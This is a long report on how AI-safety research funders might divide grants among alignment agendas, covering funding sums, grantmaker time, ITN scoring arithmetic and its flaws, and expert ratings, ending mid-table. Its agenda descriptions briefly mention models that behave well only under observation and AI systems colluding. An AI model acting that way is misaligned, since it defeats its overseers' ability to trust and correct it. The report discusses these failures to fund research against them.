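# How research funders should prioritize among competing alignment agendas

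## The decision a funder faces and how it is made today

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Outside the AI companies, much of the research depends on grants from foundations and wealthy individuals, who must divide their money among competing agendas. They have less evidence to guide them than most charities do. A foundation can compare two malaria programmes by counting cases, but alignment researchers disagree about what will go wrong with advanced AI, so work that one group considers essential can seem to another to address the wrong problem.

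An agenda is a line of alignment research with its own account of the problem and its own methods. A funder might have $50 million to give over two years, three staff members who can assess research, and five agendas to consider.

Interpretability researchers examine a trained model's internal numbers, as well as its answers, to work out what it has learned. They worry that a model could behave well under observation for reasons that will not last, and that its behaviour alone may never reveal this.

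Scalable oversight research looks for ways to help people judge work that is too long or too hard for them to check unaided, for instance by using one model to find faults in another's answer. Its supporters think the problem arises in training, because a developer who rewards whatever looks right to a human grader may get a model that is good at producing answers that look right, whether or not they are.

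Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do particular harmful things, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. They don't make a model safer by themselves, but their supporters doubt that without the tests companies or governments can tell when to hold a model back.

Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on what it would take for an AI system far more capable than people to be safe. Theorists tend to expect that techniques tuned on current models will fail as models improve.

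Multi-agent safety is the study of how many AI systems, working for different owners, interact. Each system may behave acceptably alone, but together they may collude or wreck something they share. A researcher who studies one model at a time will miss these failures.

Recent grants to these agendas vary widely in size. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, mentions $160 million for Resolution, a new organization that will pursue "rigorous alignment research". Of the five agendas, this is probably closest to alignment theory. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and three other funders offered up to $10 million in total for multi-agent safety in a joint call, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from the online grants platform Manifund. Schmidt's interpretability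 call offered between $300,000 and $1 million, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. Different funders set the first two amounts for their own reasons, so nobody chose the sixteen-to-one ratio between them.

### The sums in late 2026

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' August 2026 career review, *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, gave over $400 million on its own. It plans to give more than $1 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure depends on what is counted. Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, while Manifund gets $409 million by adding up the published grants of two Coefficient funds. In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million, about as much as it reports for all of 2025.

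80,000 Hours' best guess is that philanthropists had spent less than $5 billion in total on AI safety by mid-2026. Only part of that paid for alignment research. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), Jake Mendel, a member of Coefficient's technical safety team, reports that the team made $40 million of grants in 2024 and expected to pass $140 million in 2025.

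The table gives Manifund's figures, many of them best guesses, for the six largest funders on its list. The last column shows expected giving per staff member.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety | 2026 dollars per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 75 | $13M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 | $83M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 | $11M |
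| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 11 | $9M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | 12 | $8M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 10 | $6M |

Much more money may become available. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year, across all causes, once both companies had gone public. The Next Web reports that she put their combined philanthropic assets at roughly $370 billion, and the lower figure is a tenth of that. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026. Four days later, Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued the charitable commitments of the company and its employees at about $144 billion, $12 billion less than an estimate from the first day of trading. The founders have pledged a further $112 billion, valued at the offer price, but Anthropic's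 filing describes their pledges as "voluntary, revocable" and not legally binding. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Nobody knows what share will go to AI safety. At 5% of Ransohoff's lower figure, the field would receive another $1.85 billion a year, roughly what all thirteen funders in Manifund's full table together expect to give in 2026. Past fortunes are a reason for caution. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, says in AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard."

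### Money or grantmakers' time

Grantmakers mostly say that their scarcest resource is their own time. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main obstacle to doing more. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. The research organization FAR.AI says on its *Grantmaking* page that it considers only researchers whom trusted experts nominate, because it cannot evaluate more. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026), a managing director at Coefficient who posts as lukeprog, expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He writes that when Coefficient hires one fewer person, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

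Several of these statements come from recruitment posts, and readers pushed back. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, the writer Scott Alexander named five organizations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires part-time evaluators who allocate millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He argued that either this is easy enough for Coefficient to do too, or it is hard and the fund may be doing harm. Marcus Abramovitch, who also makes grants, divided roughly 1,400 people working on AI safety by 50 grantmakers and got 28 per grantmaker, which he didn't consider an impossible load. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the ratio leaves out people who would enter the field if someone funded them, and that finding founders for new organizations takes far longer than renewing a grant.

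Muehlhauser replied to Alexander that an organization can have room for more money and still fall below Coefficient's bar for the good done per dollar. So how scarce staff time is depends on the standard a funder sets. A funder willing to accept shallower investigations or weaker grants could spend its budget quickly, and money would then be the limit. Coefficient has moved some way in that direction. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides its investigator, and in one case $10 million went through 12 days after the first conversation.

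The best evidence that staff are the bottleneck comes from Mendel. Over about a year, his team tripled its headcount and roughly tripled its grants, and judged that the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If good opportunities had been the limit, the added grants should have been worse. But the team was grading its own work, and few of those grants could have shown results by then. Peter Favaloro, also of Open Philanthropy, had earlier complained of too few grantmakers, but added that a search for missed opportunities had turned up surprisingly few excellent technical projects ready to fund. His remark fits a shortage of proposals as well as a shortage of staff.

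Still, staff time does seem to limit how much large funders can give at their current standard, so a slow method of choosing delays grants. A grantmaker who handles $30 million to $100 million a year handles $130,000 to $435,000 per working day, assuming 230 working days a year. If five grantmakers each spend four days on a scoring exercise, they delay $2.6 million to $8.7 million in grants. For a team with $140 million to give, the exercise is worthwhile if it makes the grants 2% to 6% more valuable, even assuming the delayed money does no good at all. That is a modest improvement to require, provided the team runs the exercise only once.

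Time alone favours scoring agendas occasionally over scoring applications constantly. 80,000 Hours mentions that a single call can bring in 500 projects. If three raters score each project on three criteria and spend ten minutes on each rating, they produce 4,500 ratings in a combined 750 hours. Scoring five agendas the same way would take them seven and a half hours, or 75 hours if they spent ten times as long on each rating.

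### How funders choose now

80,000 Hours reports that AI safety grantmakers mostly rely on personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They make rough calculations, but for parts of a decision, such as how many people will attend a conference or how likely a bill is to pass. Coefficient's global health staff, by contrast, aim for each dollar to do at least 2,000 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Coefficient does not apply that target to its AI grants.

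Much of a grantmaker's attention goes to judging whether the team can carry out the plan and whether it will need close supervision, which would take time from other grants. Applicants have reason to overstate their record, so the grantmaker also talks to former colleagues and neutral experts, and may attach conditions or promise further money if the team reaches a milestone.

Funders rank agendas, but loosely. Open Philanthropy (2025) listed 21 research areas in its call for technical proposals, with a star beside its favourites and a dagger beside those for which it would set a high bar. This gave applicants a three-level rating they could act on. Elsewhere, the split between areas results from many separate decisions and can differ from what the funder expected. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $2 million to $4 million through the Freedom Track, one of three tracks in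 its main 2026 round. According to Manifund, the fund's evaluators recommended $31.22 million for that track, more than twice the total for the Main Track.

Some applicants find this unacceptable. In June 2025, an advocate whose policy group several of the large funders had turned down argued that they should write scoring rubrics, which are lists of criteria with a fixed number of points for each. The advocate had spent five years refereeing grants for homelessness services, where a rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had pledged and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges assessed whatever could not be counted, and everyone could see the final scores. The advocate argued that without something similar, grantmakers drift towards what feels familiar, favouring research over political advocacy, and neither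 they nor anyone else can detect it. A funder who disagrees with a rubric's total can still overrule it and write down why.

The complaint comes from a disappointed applicant, who is not neutral, but its description of the practice is hardly disputed. 80,000 Hours gives much the same account, and Coefficient is its main funder and the reviewer's former employer. The complaint does overstate the lack of criteria. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for its AI governance grants, including track record and strategic judgement, but gave them no weights. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder that closed in August 2026, scored applications. One manager rated an application from −5 to +5, others could add their own ratings, and the fund paid if the average cleared a threshold, which was at one time 2.9. Managers rated their overall impression of an application, without separate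 criteria.

The homelessness comparison is the weaker part of the case, because an assessor there can count apartments. The same advocate points out that grantmakers in AI governance cannot learn by trial and error, since they may never see whether a grant reduced the chance of catastrophe. The same is mostly true of alignment research. This lack of feedback is as good a reason to doubt the rubric as to distrust trained intuition, because whoever assigns the points has no results to check them against and will end up rewarding proxies such as citations. The case still supports the more modest claim that written criteria let other people see and contest a judgement.

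Coefficient's staff see the job differently. Grantmakers "don't just evaluate proposals; we elicit them," Mendel writes. He spends most of his time trying to get better proposals by writing calls, pitching ideas to researchers and pushing applicants to think bigger. When Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 to cover one experiment's computing costs, their conversations led to a $1 million grant to Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who later founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematically verifying software. A funder that only scored proposals against a rubric would have considered just the $10,000 request, because the larger project did not exist until a grantmaker asked for it.

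This is a strong objection to scoring applications but a much weaker one to scoring agendas, because a grantmaker who goes looking for proposals has already decided where to look. A colleague commenting under Mendel's post believes that without him the team would have made fewer and weaker grants in interpretability and theory, areas the colleague knew less well. Mendel writes that if Coefficient is neglecting something, the likely reason is that nobody there has had time to think about it or can tell good proposals from bad. Another commenter, who wants more money for the hardest theoretical problems, also traces the shortfall to the staff, saying that most of the grantmakers do not share the theorists' model of the problem. This evidence suggests that the split of funding between agendas depends considerably on whom the funder happened to hire. That split may be a good one, but nobody arrived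 at it by comparing the agendas.

### What scoring would add

The scoring tool most familiar to these funders is ITN, short for importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the good done if someone solves the problem. Tractability is the progress that would come from a proportional increase in resources, such as 10% more money. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already has. ITN belongs to a much larger family of methods called multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA). In all of them, the user rates each candidate on several criteria and then combines the ratings, often with weights that set how much each criterion counts relative to the others. Engineers and public agencies use MCDA for choices such as where to put a power station, in which cost, noise and safety have no common unit.

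A funder who applies either to alignment needs to rate marginal value, the good done by the next dollar, which can differ sharply from the average. Suppose the first $20 million given to an agenda paid for the four best teams in the world, and no fifth team exists. The agenda's record will look superb, but another $5 million will achieve almost nothing. The funder should therefore compare specific extra sums for each agenda over a stated period, rather than "interpretability" against "theory" as a whole. This report calls each such option a candidate.

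Unlike hurried and unrecorded judgement, scoring makes a funder look at every agenda, including those that nobody on the staff knows well, and leaves a record for others to dispute. It also has faults that decision theorists have known about for decades. Adding a third agenda can reverse the order of the first two under some ways of combining the ratings. Criteria can overlap, so that a single advantage counts twice. Raters who like an agenda in general may also mark it up on every criterion. A funder deciding whether to use scoring therefore needs to know whether scores improve on the unaided judgement of informed grantmakers, and which of these faults better methods can fix.

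## Defining the agendas and the quantity to estimate

A funder comparing agendas needs to estimate how much good the next dollar would do in each. Few people can estimate this directly for alignment theory or interpretability, so the ITN framework divides it into estimates of importance, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky devised it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* page. It began as an informal list of considerations, with no rule for trading one against another. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave each factor units so that users could multiply them.

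### From three factors to good per dollar

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses Cotton-Barratt's version, which defines each factor as a ratio:

- Importance is the good done per percentage point of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage points solved per 1% increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar.

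When a rater multiplies the three, the percentage points solved cancel, and so does the percentage increase in resources. What remains is good done per extra dollar. In symbols, let G be the good done, P the percentage of the problem solved and W the money going into it:

dG/dW = dG/dP × dP/(dW/W) × 1/W

The last factor is one divided by current spending. A 1% increase takes $100,000 for an agenda that has $10 million and $800,000 for one that has $80 million.

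Here is an example with invented numbers, in which "units" measure good done and spending covers the two years the funder is planning for.

| | Interpretability | Multi-agent safety |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving the whole problem | 1,000 units | 400 units |
| Share solved by 10% more money | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Spending already expected | $80M | $10M |
| Good done by the next $1M | 0.625 units | 0.8 units |

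For interpretability, solving one percentage point of the problem is worth 10 units, a 1% increase in funding solves 0.05 points, and $1 million is a 1.25% increase, so the next $1 million produces 10 × 0.05 × 1.25 = 0.625 units. For multi-agent safety, the same calculation gives 4 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.8 units. The next $1 million does more good in multi-agent safety, even though solving that problem is worth less and a 1% increase in funding solves less of it. This is because multi-agent safety has an eighth as much funding, so $1 million increases its funding by a larger percentage.

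### Adding points instead of multiplying

Raters find it awkward to multiply numbers that range from a few dollars to billions, so 80,000 Hours has them use a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean that a factor is ten times as large. A problem that receives $100 million a year scores 6 for neglectedness, and one that receives $10 million scores 8. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, adding the three scores is equivalent to multiplying the three factors.

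In the example, interpretability leads by 0.8 points on importance and 0.8 on tractability, but multi-agent safety leads by 1.8 on neglectedness. Multi-agent safety therefore scores 0.2 points higher overall, which agrees with the comparison of 0.8 units against 0.625.

This arithmetic works only if all three factors have equal weight. A committee might count importance twice because it thinks importance matters most. The total would then be the logarithm of importance squared times tractability times neglectedness, which doesn't measure good per dollar or anything else a funder wants. Interpretability would go from 0.2 points behind to 0.6 ahead, even though the committee still expected each dollar to achieve the same amount. A funder with evidence of how unreliable a rating is can reasonably pull it towards the average, because that corrects the rating and doesn't express a view about which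 factor matters most.

The scale is also coarse. 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a ranking when two problems differ by four points or more, and regards a difference of three or less as more like a close call. Three points is a factor of about 32. That is tolerable for comparing global health, which receives about $300 billion a year, with factory farming, which receives less than $100 million. But a funder choosing between alignment agendas would care a lot if one did twice as much good per dollar as another. That difference would be only 0.6 points, so the scores might identify a hopeless agenda but can't rank two good ones.

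### When low spending is a good sign

Neglectedness is hard to interpret, more so than the other factors, although it is the easiest to look up. It is most informative when returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of money buys the same amount of progress. Then P = a log W, where P is progress, W is spending and a is a constant, and the next dollar produces a/W of progress. Multiplying a by importance gives the agenda's coefficient, which in the example is 50 for interpretability and 8 for multi-agent safety. Dividing each coefficient by current spending in millions gives 0.625 and 0.8 again. 80,000 Hours considers logarithmic returns the most likely, since people tend to take the best opportunities first.

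The link does not hold for returns curves of other shapes. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) point out in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* that if every dollar buys the same progress, tractability in the ITN sense rises in proportion to spending and exactly offsets the fall in neglectedness. The product of the ITN factors is still correct, but a rater who raises neglectedness because the budget is small, without lowering tractability to match, will overrate the agenda.

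Thresholds cause worse trouble for neglectedness ratings. *Against neglectedness*, a 2017 essay by a writer who posts as Arepo, describes "clustered value problems", in which partial progress does little good until the work is complete. Arepo's examples include eradicating a disease and getting a powerful AI exactly right. Similarly, a method for proving an AI system safe might cost $100 million in all and be useless until complete. If others have spent $20 million and lost interest, another $5 million achieves nothing, but if they have spent $95 million, the same $5 million completes the method. The neglectedness rating is nevertheless almost five times higher for the abandoned project.

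One reply to Arepo mentions a model of Cotton-Barratt's in which neglectedness follows from funders' uncertainty instead of being assumed. Funders seldom know where the threshold is. Suppose a funder knows only that the full cost lies between $10 million and $10 billion, with each factor of ten equally likely. If the field has spent $50 million without success, the next $5 million has a 1.8% chance of reaching the solution. If it has spent $500 million, the chance is 0.3%. Uncertainty about difficulty therefore produces roughly the diminishing returns that ITN needs, but not once informed people can tell that a project is nearly finished or that it needs a large team before it can start.

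Arepo has several other objections. If nobody has worked on a problem, the formula divides by zero. A large problem has more easy pieces, so its returns should diminish more slowly than a small one's. Groundwork can make later work more productive, and a crowded field may be spending its money badly. In a list of 76 British animal charities, Arepo found four that appeared to focus on factory farming, so a newcomer to that field could still find excellent work. As a commenter noted, the division by zero is the least serious of these objections, because a funder can switch to absolute amounts in the rare case where an agenda has no money. The others are good reasons to check what the existing money buys before counting it against an agenda.

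Diminishing returns depend partly on people choosing the best projects first. In another exchange under the essay, Arepo observed that people who choose that well would also have gone into the best causes, so crowding would be evidence that a cause is good. A commenter replied that people reason differently within a cause than between causes, so they could choose the best projects without having chosen the best cause. They were discussing world problems, and the reply applies less to alignment agendas, because choosing between interpretability and theory is a choice within a cause. Researchers who understand both have some reason for picking one, so if many of them avoid an agenda, that is some evidence against it. The evidence is weak, because researchers also follow salaries, supervisors and fashion.

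80,000 Hours' questionnaire also introduces an error by asking raters how much of a problem a doubling of effort would solve. A doubling is easier to picture than a 1% increase, but the estimate averages returns over a large change. A commenter gave the example of a village where each person receives $2,000 and a donor is considering giving each another $1,000. The doubling method predicted a gain of 2.5 units of wellbeing per person, but the true gain was 3. If returns are logarithmic, the method understates every agenda's marginal value by the same 31%, so the ranking doesn't change. The ranking may change if the agendas' returns curves have different shapes.

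*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a draft from October 2025, defends the formula on the grounds that it is just the chain rule from calculus, which holds for a curve of any shape. This correctly answers the charge that the formula assumes diminishing returns. But a rater who treats a small budget as a point in an agenda's favour is still relying on an assumption about the curve's shape. The draft also concedes that the factors are not independent, so multiplying their averages can give the wrong average for their product.

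### Leverage and direct estimates

MacAskill and his co-authors replace tractability with the ease of the problem, meaning the average progress per dollar to a full solution. They replace neglectedness with leverage, which is the progress made by the next dollar divided by that average. If solving an agenda completely would cost $500 million, the average is 0.2% of the problem per million. If the next million would solve only 0.1%, leverage is 0.5. If a new tool then lets the next million solve 0.3%, leverage rises to 1.5, however much others have already spent. These measures suit a field in which a new model or method can suddenly make old questions answerable.

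The drawback is that the funder needs the total cost of a full solution, which nobody knows for any alignment agenda. The funder can still make a rougher estimate by asking whether the next grant is likely to achieve more or less than a typical grant to the same agenda, and why. The reason has to be something specific that a colleague can check, such as a new tool or a team that has run out of good ideas.

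Some critics would drop the factors altogether. *How should we prioritise among the world's problems?* (Michael Plant, 2019) reports that John Halstead treats neglectedness as just one of the things that determine tractability. On that view, anyone who can fill in all three ITN factors in their proper units already knows how much good the next dollar does, so separating the factors only adds work. A direct estimate of marginal cost-effectiveness also needs no assumption about diminishing returns. ITN is then a fallback for cases where nobody has even a rough idea of what more money would accomplish.

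Defenders answer that people often find the pieces easier to estimate than the whole. One of Arepo's commenters argued that this is the framework's whole point, and that anyone who finds a more convenient split should use it. Plant thinks the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A rater can't put a number on tractability without a particular solution in mind, so rating a problem amounts to rating the best solutions the rater knows. Plant therefore recommends first discarding problems where every solution is plainly poor, then using intuition to compare the best known solutions to the remaining problems, and finally doing explicit calculations for specific projects.

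Plant's procedure suits a funder with five agendas and three staff. ITN is quick enough for the first pass. For the shortlist, direct estimates have a practical advantage because they begin with questions a grantmaker can answer. An extra $5 million would pay ten researchers $250,000 a year for two years, and a grantmaker can find out who they might be, what they would work on and whether they would have done it anyway. The last step, estimating how much their results would lower the risk of catastrophe, is as speculative as any importance rating. Plant also warns that a funder who rules out a whole category is unlikely to look there again. An agenda's best project may not exist until a grantmaker asks for it, as with Gross's $1 million grant from Coefficient, so a promising agenda could easily fail the first pass.

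### Agendas that share people and results

80,000 Hours designed its framework to compare problems such as health in developing countries, solar energy and criminal justice reform. Alignment agendas are easier to compare in one respect. 80,000 Hours says its importance ratings are most robust when all the problems share a yardstick, and alignment agendas share one because they all aim to make advanced AI less likely to go badly wrong.

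In other respects, alignment agendas are harder to compare. The value of one can depend on whether another succeeds, whereas criminal justice reform is worth about as much whether or not solar panels get cheaper. Suppose interpretability and scalable oversight could each cut the risk of some disaster from 10% to 4%, and together could cut it to 3%. Either alone would reduce the risk by six percentage points, but the second to succeed would reduce it by only one more. A rater who scores each agenda as though the others did not exist will therefore count much of the benefit twice.

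The agendas also draw on the same researchers. If a grant lets a multi-agent group hire ten people and six of them come from interpretability or evaluations, the field gains only four researchers. The funder should subtract the value of the work those six would otherwise have done. But one agenda's tools and results can also help the others. Software for reading a model's internal states may help evaluators as much as the interpretability team that built it, and 80,000 Hours suggests adding such spillovers to the importance rating.

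Funders can still use ITN within a field, but raters need a shared forecast of what the rest of the field will look like over the period. They should rate each candidate by what it would add to the field as forecast.

### Work that is neglected for a reason

Staff at AE Studio, a software consultancy that began doing alignment research, make the case for funding neglected approaches. They argue that the field has explored only a small part of the space of possible approaches, and that the dominant agendas may be better than similar alternatives but far from the best. Their ten suggestions include reverse-engineering how the brain produces empathy and using brain-computer interfaces to make alignment researchers more capable. In their simple model, each of 100 neglected approaches has an independent 1% chance of being crucial, so the chance that at least one is crucial is 1 − 0.99^100, or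 about 63%. With 1,000 approaches, it is over 99%.

The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out cost. If a serious test of one approach costs $2 million, a $50 million budget covers 25 approaches, and the chance that at least one is crucial falls to 22%. That figure assumes each approach has a 1% chance of being crucial. At 0.1% each, it falls to 2.5%. It is easy to list a hundred untried ideas, and nothing in the model separates plausible ones from filler. The chances are also unlikely to be independent, since many of the approaches could fail for the same reason.

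80,000 Hours argues that neglectedness is a good proxy only if others are neglecting the area for bad reasons. Plant adds that a problem can be large and neglected because it is intractable. 80,000 Hours notes that ageing research is neglected partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard.

A funder should find out why an agenda has so little money. AE Studio suggests that alignment researchers mostly come from mathematics and computer science and haven't seen the best work in cognitive science. If so, that is a bad reason, and Coefficient's staff have similarly admitted that they fund less in areas they don't know well. It would be a better reason if several competent groups had tried the approach and given up. A funder would probably learn more from talking to a few people who left an agenda than from looking at its budget.

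### Narrow labels and split categories

A funder can change an agenda's rating just by redrawing its boundary. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to rate higher than broad ones. Combating malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health, and someone with a favourite cause can exploit this. Similarly, "detecting deception from a model's internal states" will probably outscore "interpretability" if the rest of the list consists of broad agendas. The rating may be accurate, but comparing it with the other agendas' ratings is unfair until someone has picked out the most promising part of each of those too.

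Splitting an agenda can also inflate its parts' scores. If the $80 million interpretability agenda is divided into eight equal parts, each has $10 million and scores 1.8 points higher on neglectedness than the whole. A consistent rater would cut each part's importance to an eighth of the whole's, which would leave the total score unchanged. But a rater who thinks of interpretability as vital is likely to give every part the importance of the whole. To prevent this mistake, 80,000 Hours tells its users to assess importance and neglectedness together, using the same definition of the problem for both.

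The number of items on the list affects judgement even when nobody is trying to manipulate the result. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) showed that people who assign probabilities to a list of events lean towards giving each the same probability. Fox and Clemen think people start from equal probabilities and adjust too little. The effect, known as partition dependence, appeared across five studies. It was weaker among people who knew the subject better, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

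Suppose a rater thinks there is a 20% chance that interpretability will prove the most valuable of five agendas. Equal shares would also give it 20%, so starting from them does not distort the rater's estimate. If the funder splits interpretability into three, making seven agendas, the three parts start with a combined 43%, and a rater who adjusts only halfway back towards 20% ends at 31%. With the 21 research areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, each area would have started at just under 5%.

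Grouping also affects how people divide money. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) found that the way people grouped beneficiaries changed how much each received. Later evidence on the probability effect is more qualified. In 2025 Ding and Feldman repeated several experiments from an earlier paper with 603 American participants, and the review on Peer Community In concludes that partitioning biases people's starting estimates only sometimes, and then only partly. None of these experiments involved alignment grantmakers, who know their subject better than most participants did. But a funder can easily guard against the effect by having two groups of raters work from lists with different splits. If interpretability's total share differs a lot between the lists, the ratings are partly an artefact of the categories.

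There is no standard list of alignment agendas. The 2023 *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* warns that its categories overlap substantially, and Gavin, one of its authors, writes that the live agendas had changed completely in five years. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt* (2025) uses different categories, listing privacy, theft of models and uncertainty quantification alongside interpretability. An agenda can also change direction while keeping its name. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2025 moving from an ambitious effort to reverse-engineer models towards solving practical safety problems directly, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A rating of "interpretability" from before that change may describe work that the team no longer does.

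### Stating the sum and the period

Because the labels are unstable, raters need a full description of each candidate, such as "An extra $5 million over two years, on top of the $10 million that others are likely to give, for about ten researchers studying how AI agents collude." Raters who disagree will then at least be judging the same proposal.

The ranking of two agendas can depend on how much money is being added. In the earlier example, the next $1 million does more good in multi-agent safety, but marginal value falls faster in a small agenda than in a large one as funding grows. With logarithmic returns, the total gain is the coefficient times the natural logarithm of the ratio of new total spending to old. For an extra $5 million, that is 8 × ln(15/10), or 3.2 units, for multi-agent safety, and 50 × ln(85/80), or 3.0 units, for interpretability. For an extra $10 million, the gains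 are 5.5 and 5.9, so interpretability leads. The crossover is at about $7.5 million. A committee comparing these agendas therefore needs to specify the sum. Rating every agenda at two sums would reveal the reversal and take only twice as long.

The period matters because research groups grow slowly. $5 million spent over two years supports ten people at $250,000 a year. The same amount spent in six months would have to support forty, and a small agenda may not have forty suitable people or anyone to supervise them. The period also determines the baseline, which should be the funder's best estimate of what others will give over those two years, rather than what they gave last year. If another funder puts $10 million into the multi-agent agenda in the example, spending doubles and the value of the next million falls from 0.8 units to 0.4.

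### Counting what others already spend

Neglectedness seems to be the only factor a funder could simply look up. In December 2026, Pranjal Garg tried a sensible way to measure it in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of four training programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and tagged each with research themes to see where the field is directing new researchers.

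Projects are hard to count by agenda because one project can have several labels. SPAR's *Research Projects* page lists 137 projects for spring 2026. One of them, from the University of California, Berkeley, aims to spot harmful intentions in a model's internal signals and halt the model before it acts. SPAR labels it as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. Counting it once under each label would count it three times. If the average SPAR project had two labels, the label totals would add up to 274. Counting it as a third of a project under each label would assume an even split that nobody has measured.

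Counts of fellowship projects are also a poor guide to funding. Two projects count equally even if one occupies a student for a few months and the other is an offshoot of a large laboratory's main research programme. The counts also reflect what mentors choose to offer beginners, so they will tend to leave out work that requires access to a company's secure systems or years of mathematical training.

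Counts of papers can give a different picture. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) classed 39% of the leading companies' published safety papers as work on better ways to use human feedback where people struggle to judge a model's answers, a category close to scalable oversight. That agenda would look crowded to a funder who includes company research but might look neglected to one who counts only philanthropic grants. 80,000 Hours would generally count only deliberate effort and lower the tractability rating to account for other work, reasoning that others will already have tried the most promising ideas. This works only if the same people rate both neglectedness and tractability and remember to make the adjustment.

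Grant databases such as Manifund's *Trace* use public sources, so they can't include private gifts or companies' own spending. The published maps of the field also need checking. One group listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* reported that the links to the group's three outputs were correct, but that a language model seemed to have invented the titles.

Misestimating spending by a factor of two moves the neglectedness score by 0.6 points, three times the gap between the two agendas in the example, so it is sensible to give a range. If interpretability's expected spending is between $50 million and $120 million, its next $1 million does between 1.0 and 0.4 units of good, which could be more or less than the 0.8 units for multi-agent safety. A funder should then treat the two as tied and put its effort into learning what the extra money would buy.

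### Candidates that could do harm

Some alignment work might do harm. Research that helps people supervise a model can also help a company train a more powerful one, and a method for drawing out dangerous abilities during a test can also be used outside it. AE Studio acknowledges that many of its proposals could do harm as well as good. Brain-computer interfaces that made people more competent would also make bad actors more competent, and might give AI systems information useful for manipulating people.

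A logarithmic score cannot represent an agenda that does no good or does harm, because zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm. Even the lowest scores in 80,000 Hours' tables stand for small positive effects. Adding a "risk of harm" criterion that subtracts points doesn't solve the problem, because subtracting points on a logarithmic scale means dividing the estimated good. Subtracting two points divides it by 10 and subtracting ten divides it by 100,000, but the estimate stays positive.

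Ignoring possible harm can cause a large error. If a project has a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 20 units of harm, its expected value is 7 − 6 = 1 unit. Raters who consider only the benefit will put it at 7, an overestimate of 1.7 points. If the chance of harm is 40% and the chance of benefit 60%, the expected value is −2, and the funder would do better not to fund the project.

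AE Studio's rule is that an agenda isn't viable if its risks can't be avoided. This veto is simple, but a strict reading would exclude much useful research, since most ways of understanding or controlling a model could also help someone improve it. A better approach is for raters to estimate benefits and harms separately in ordinary units, subtract the harms from the benefits, and convert to a logarithm only if the result is clearly positive. Raters will disagree about the harms, often more than about the benefits. If informed raters disagree about whether a candidate's expected value is positive or negative, the funder should look more closely at how the harm would come about, and perhaps attach a condition to the grant, such as restricting who can see the results, before comparing it with other candidates.

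## Collecting ratings from experts

Three staff members are unlikely to know five agendas well enough to rate them all, so a funder has to ask people who do the research. The broadest attempt so far is O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues' *Expert Survey* (2025), which divided technical safety and security research into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. The 53 who took part made 546 assessments, about ten each, or an average of 5.2 per area.

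Raters marked their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For importance, the statement was that resolving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion of economic damage. For tractability, it was that an additional targeted investment of about $10 million over the next two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements" on those challenges. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, which can't exceed 25. These are their top five areas:

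| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
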